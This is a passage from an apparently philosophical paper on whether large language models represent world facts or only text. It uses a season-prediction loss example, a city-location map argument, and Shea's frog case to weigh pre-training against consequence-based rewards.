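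Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, proposes that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions constructed by its makers, rather than the world directly or the structure of natural languages. This fits post-training well, since developers decide which answers are appropriate. Because Ruyant is applying theories of how scientific models represent, the claim concerns the whole model as something people use. Particular activations could still be about cities, just as a novel about imaginary events can refer to the real London.

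### Whether predicting text requires the facts

Suppose someone earns her living by guessing tomorrow's headline about the weather. Her best method may be to forecast the weather and then work out how the newspaper will describe it. She succeeds when her guess matches the headline's words, but her forecast is about the weather, and a better forecast earns her more money. Similarly, a base model could have distal content even though its task is to predict text.

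*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar case about truth. Tracking what is true is useful in so many contexts that we should take seriously the hypothesis that a text predictor does so. How useful it is depends on what the text reveals. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a precise way to state this. Let P_w(· | c) be the probabilities of the next token after the text c when the world is in state w. Two states of the world, w₁ and w₂, are *linguistically equivalent* if

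P_w₁(· | c) = P_w₂(· | c) for every text c

If two states are equivalent, no text can distinguish them. If they are not equivalent, a model that fails to separate them may predict text less well. In an invented example, half of a set of passages take place in winter and half in summer, and the next word at some point is either "snow" or "sand". It is "snow" in 90% of the winter passages and 10% of the summer ones. A model whose activations do not distinguish the seasons can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, which gives an average log loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that distinguishes them can give the more likely word for each season a probability of 0.9, which lowers the average to 0.33.

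Until someone writes about the move, the states of Poland before and after it are linguistically equivalent, so a model that doesn't distinguish them has no higher training loss. Pre-training can favour tracking the facts only as far as they affect what people write.

The location of a city also differs from the season in that it is the same in every passage. A model has to infer the season from context, but it can build Lisbon's location into its fixed associations for "Lisbon". The pressure to form a map has to come from the benefit of storing facts compactly. Thousands of sentences about neighbours, distances and flight times follow roughly from a few coordinates, so storing the coordinates may take less capacity than storing the sentences. Llama-2-7B orders places poorly within their countries, which suggests that a precise map would not have saved enough capacity to be worth forming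 in a model of its size.

*Task Ecologies* also counts cultural and informational conditions among the states of the world. On this view, a model that goes on answering "Warsaw" is tracking something real, the habits of people who write about Poland. This weakens the general contrast between the world and text, but what people write about the capital is still distinct from where the government sits. The model's internal state would accurately represent the first without representing the second.

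### Flies, food and next words

In Shea's frog example, flies, small dark moving things and food went together where the frog's ancestors lived, so selection for catching any one of them was also selection for catching the others. A critic could say that a language model's history is just as indeterminate, because the next word, what writers believe and the truth also went together in its training data.

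Shea settles the frog's case by asking which of these explains why the habit survived, and we can ask the same about "Warsaw". Training raised the probability of that word because it came next in the corpus, and it came next because Warsaw is the capital of Poland. One might conclude that this fact, like the frog's food, is the deeper cause and so belongs in the description of the task.

The two cases differ in when the deeper cause acts. Food matters to the frog through what happens after it snaps. If its ancestors had caught only pellets, they would have starved, however much the pellets looked like flies. The fact about the capital acts before the model makes its prediction, by influencing what people write. If they had written "Warsaw" for some other reason, training would have adjusted the weights in exactly the same way. This supports Williams's claim that a base model's task is to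 match words. It counts against the claim that human feedback makes truth the target, because there too the facts act beforehand, through what raters already believe.

A check that depends on consequences would be closer to the frog's case. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, a faulty program fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. A comparable check for geography would be to reward a model for planning a journey only if the traveller arrived. Such a model would come closer to the standard that Yildirim and Paul set, even if it received the result of each journey as text. The well-known world map in the Llama-2 models came from pre-training alone, without this kind of reward.
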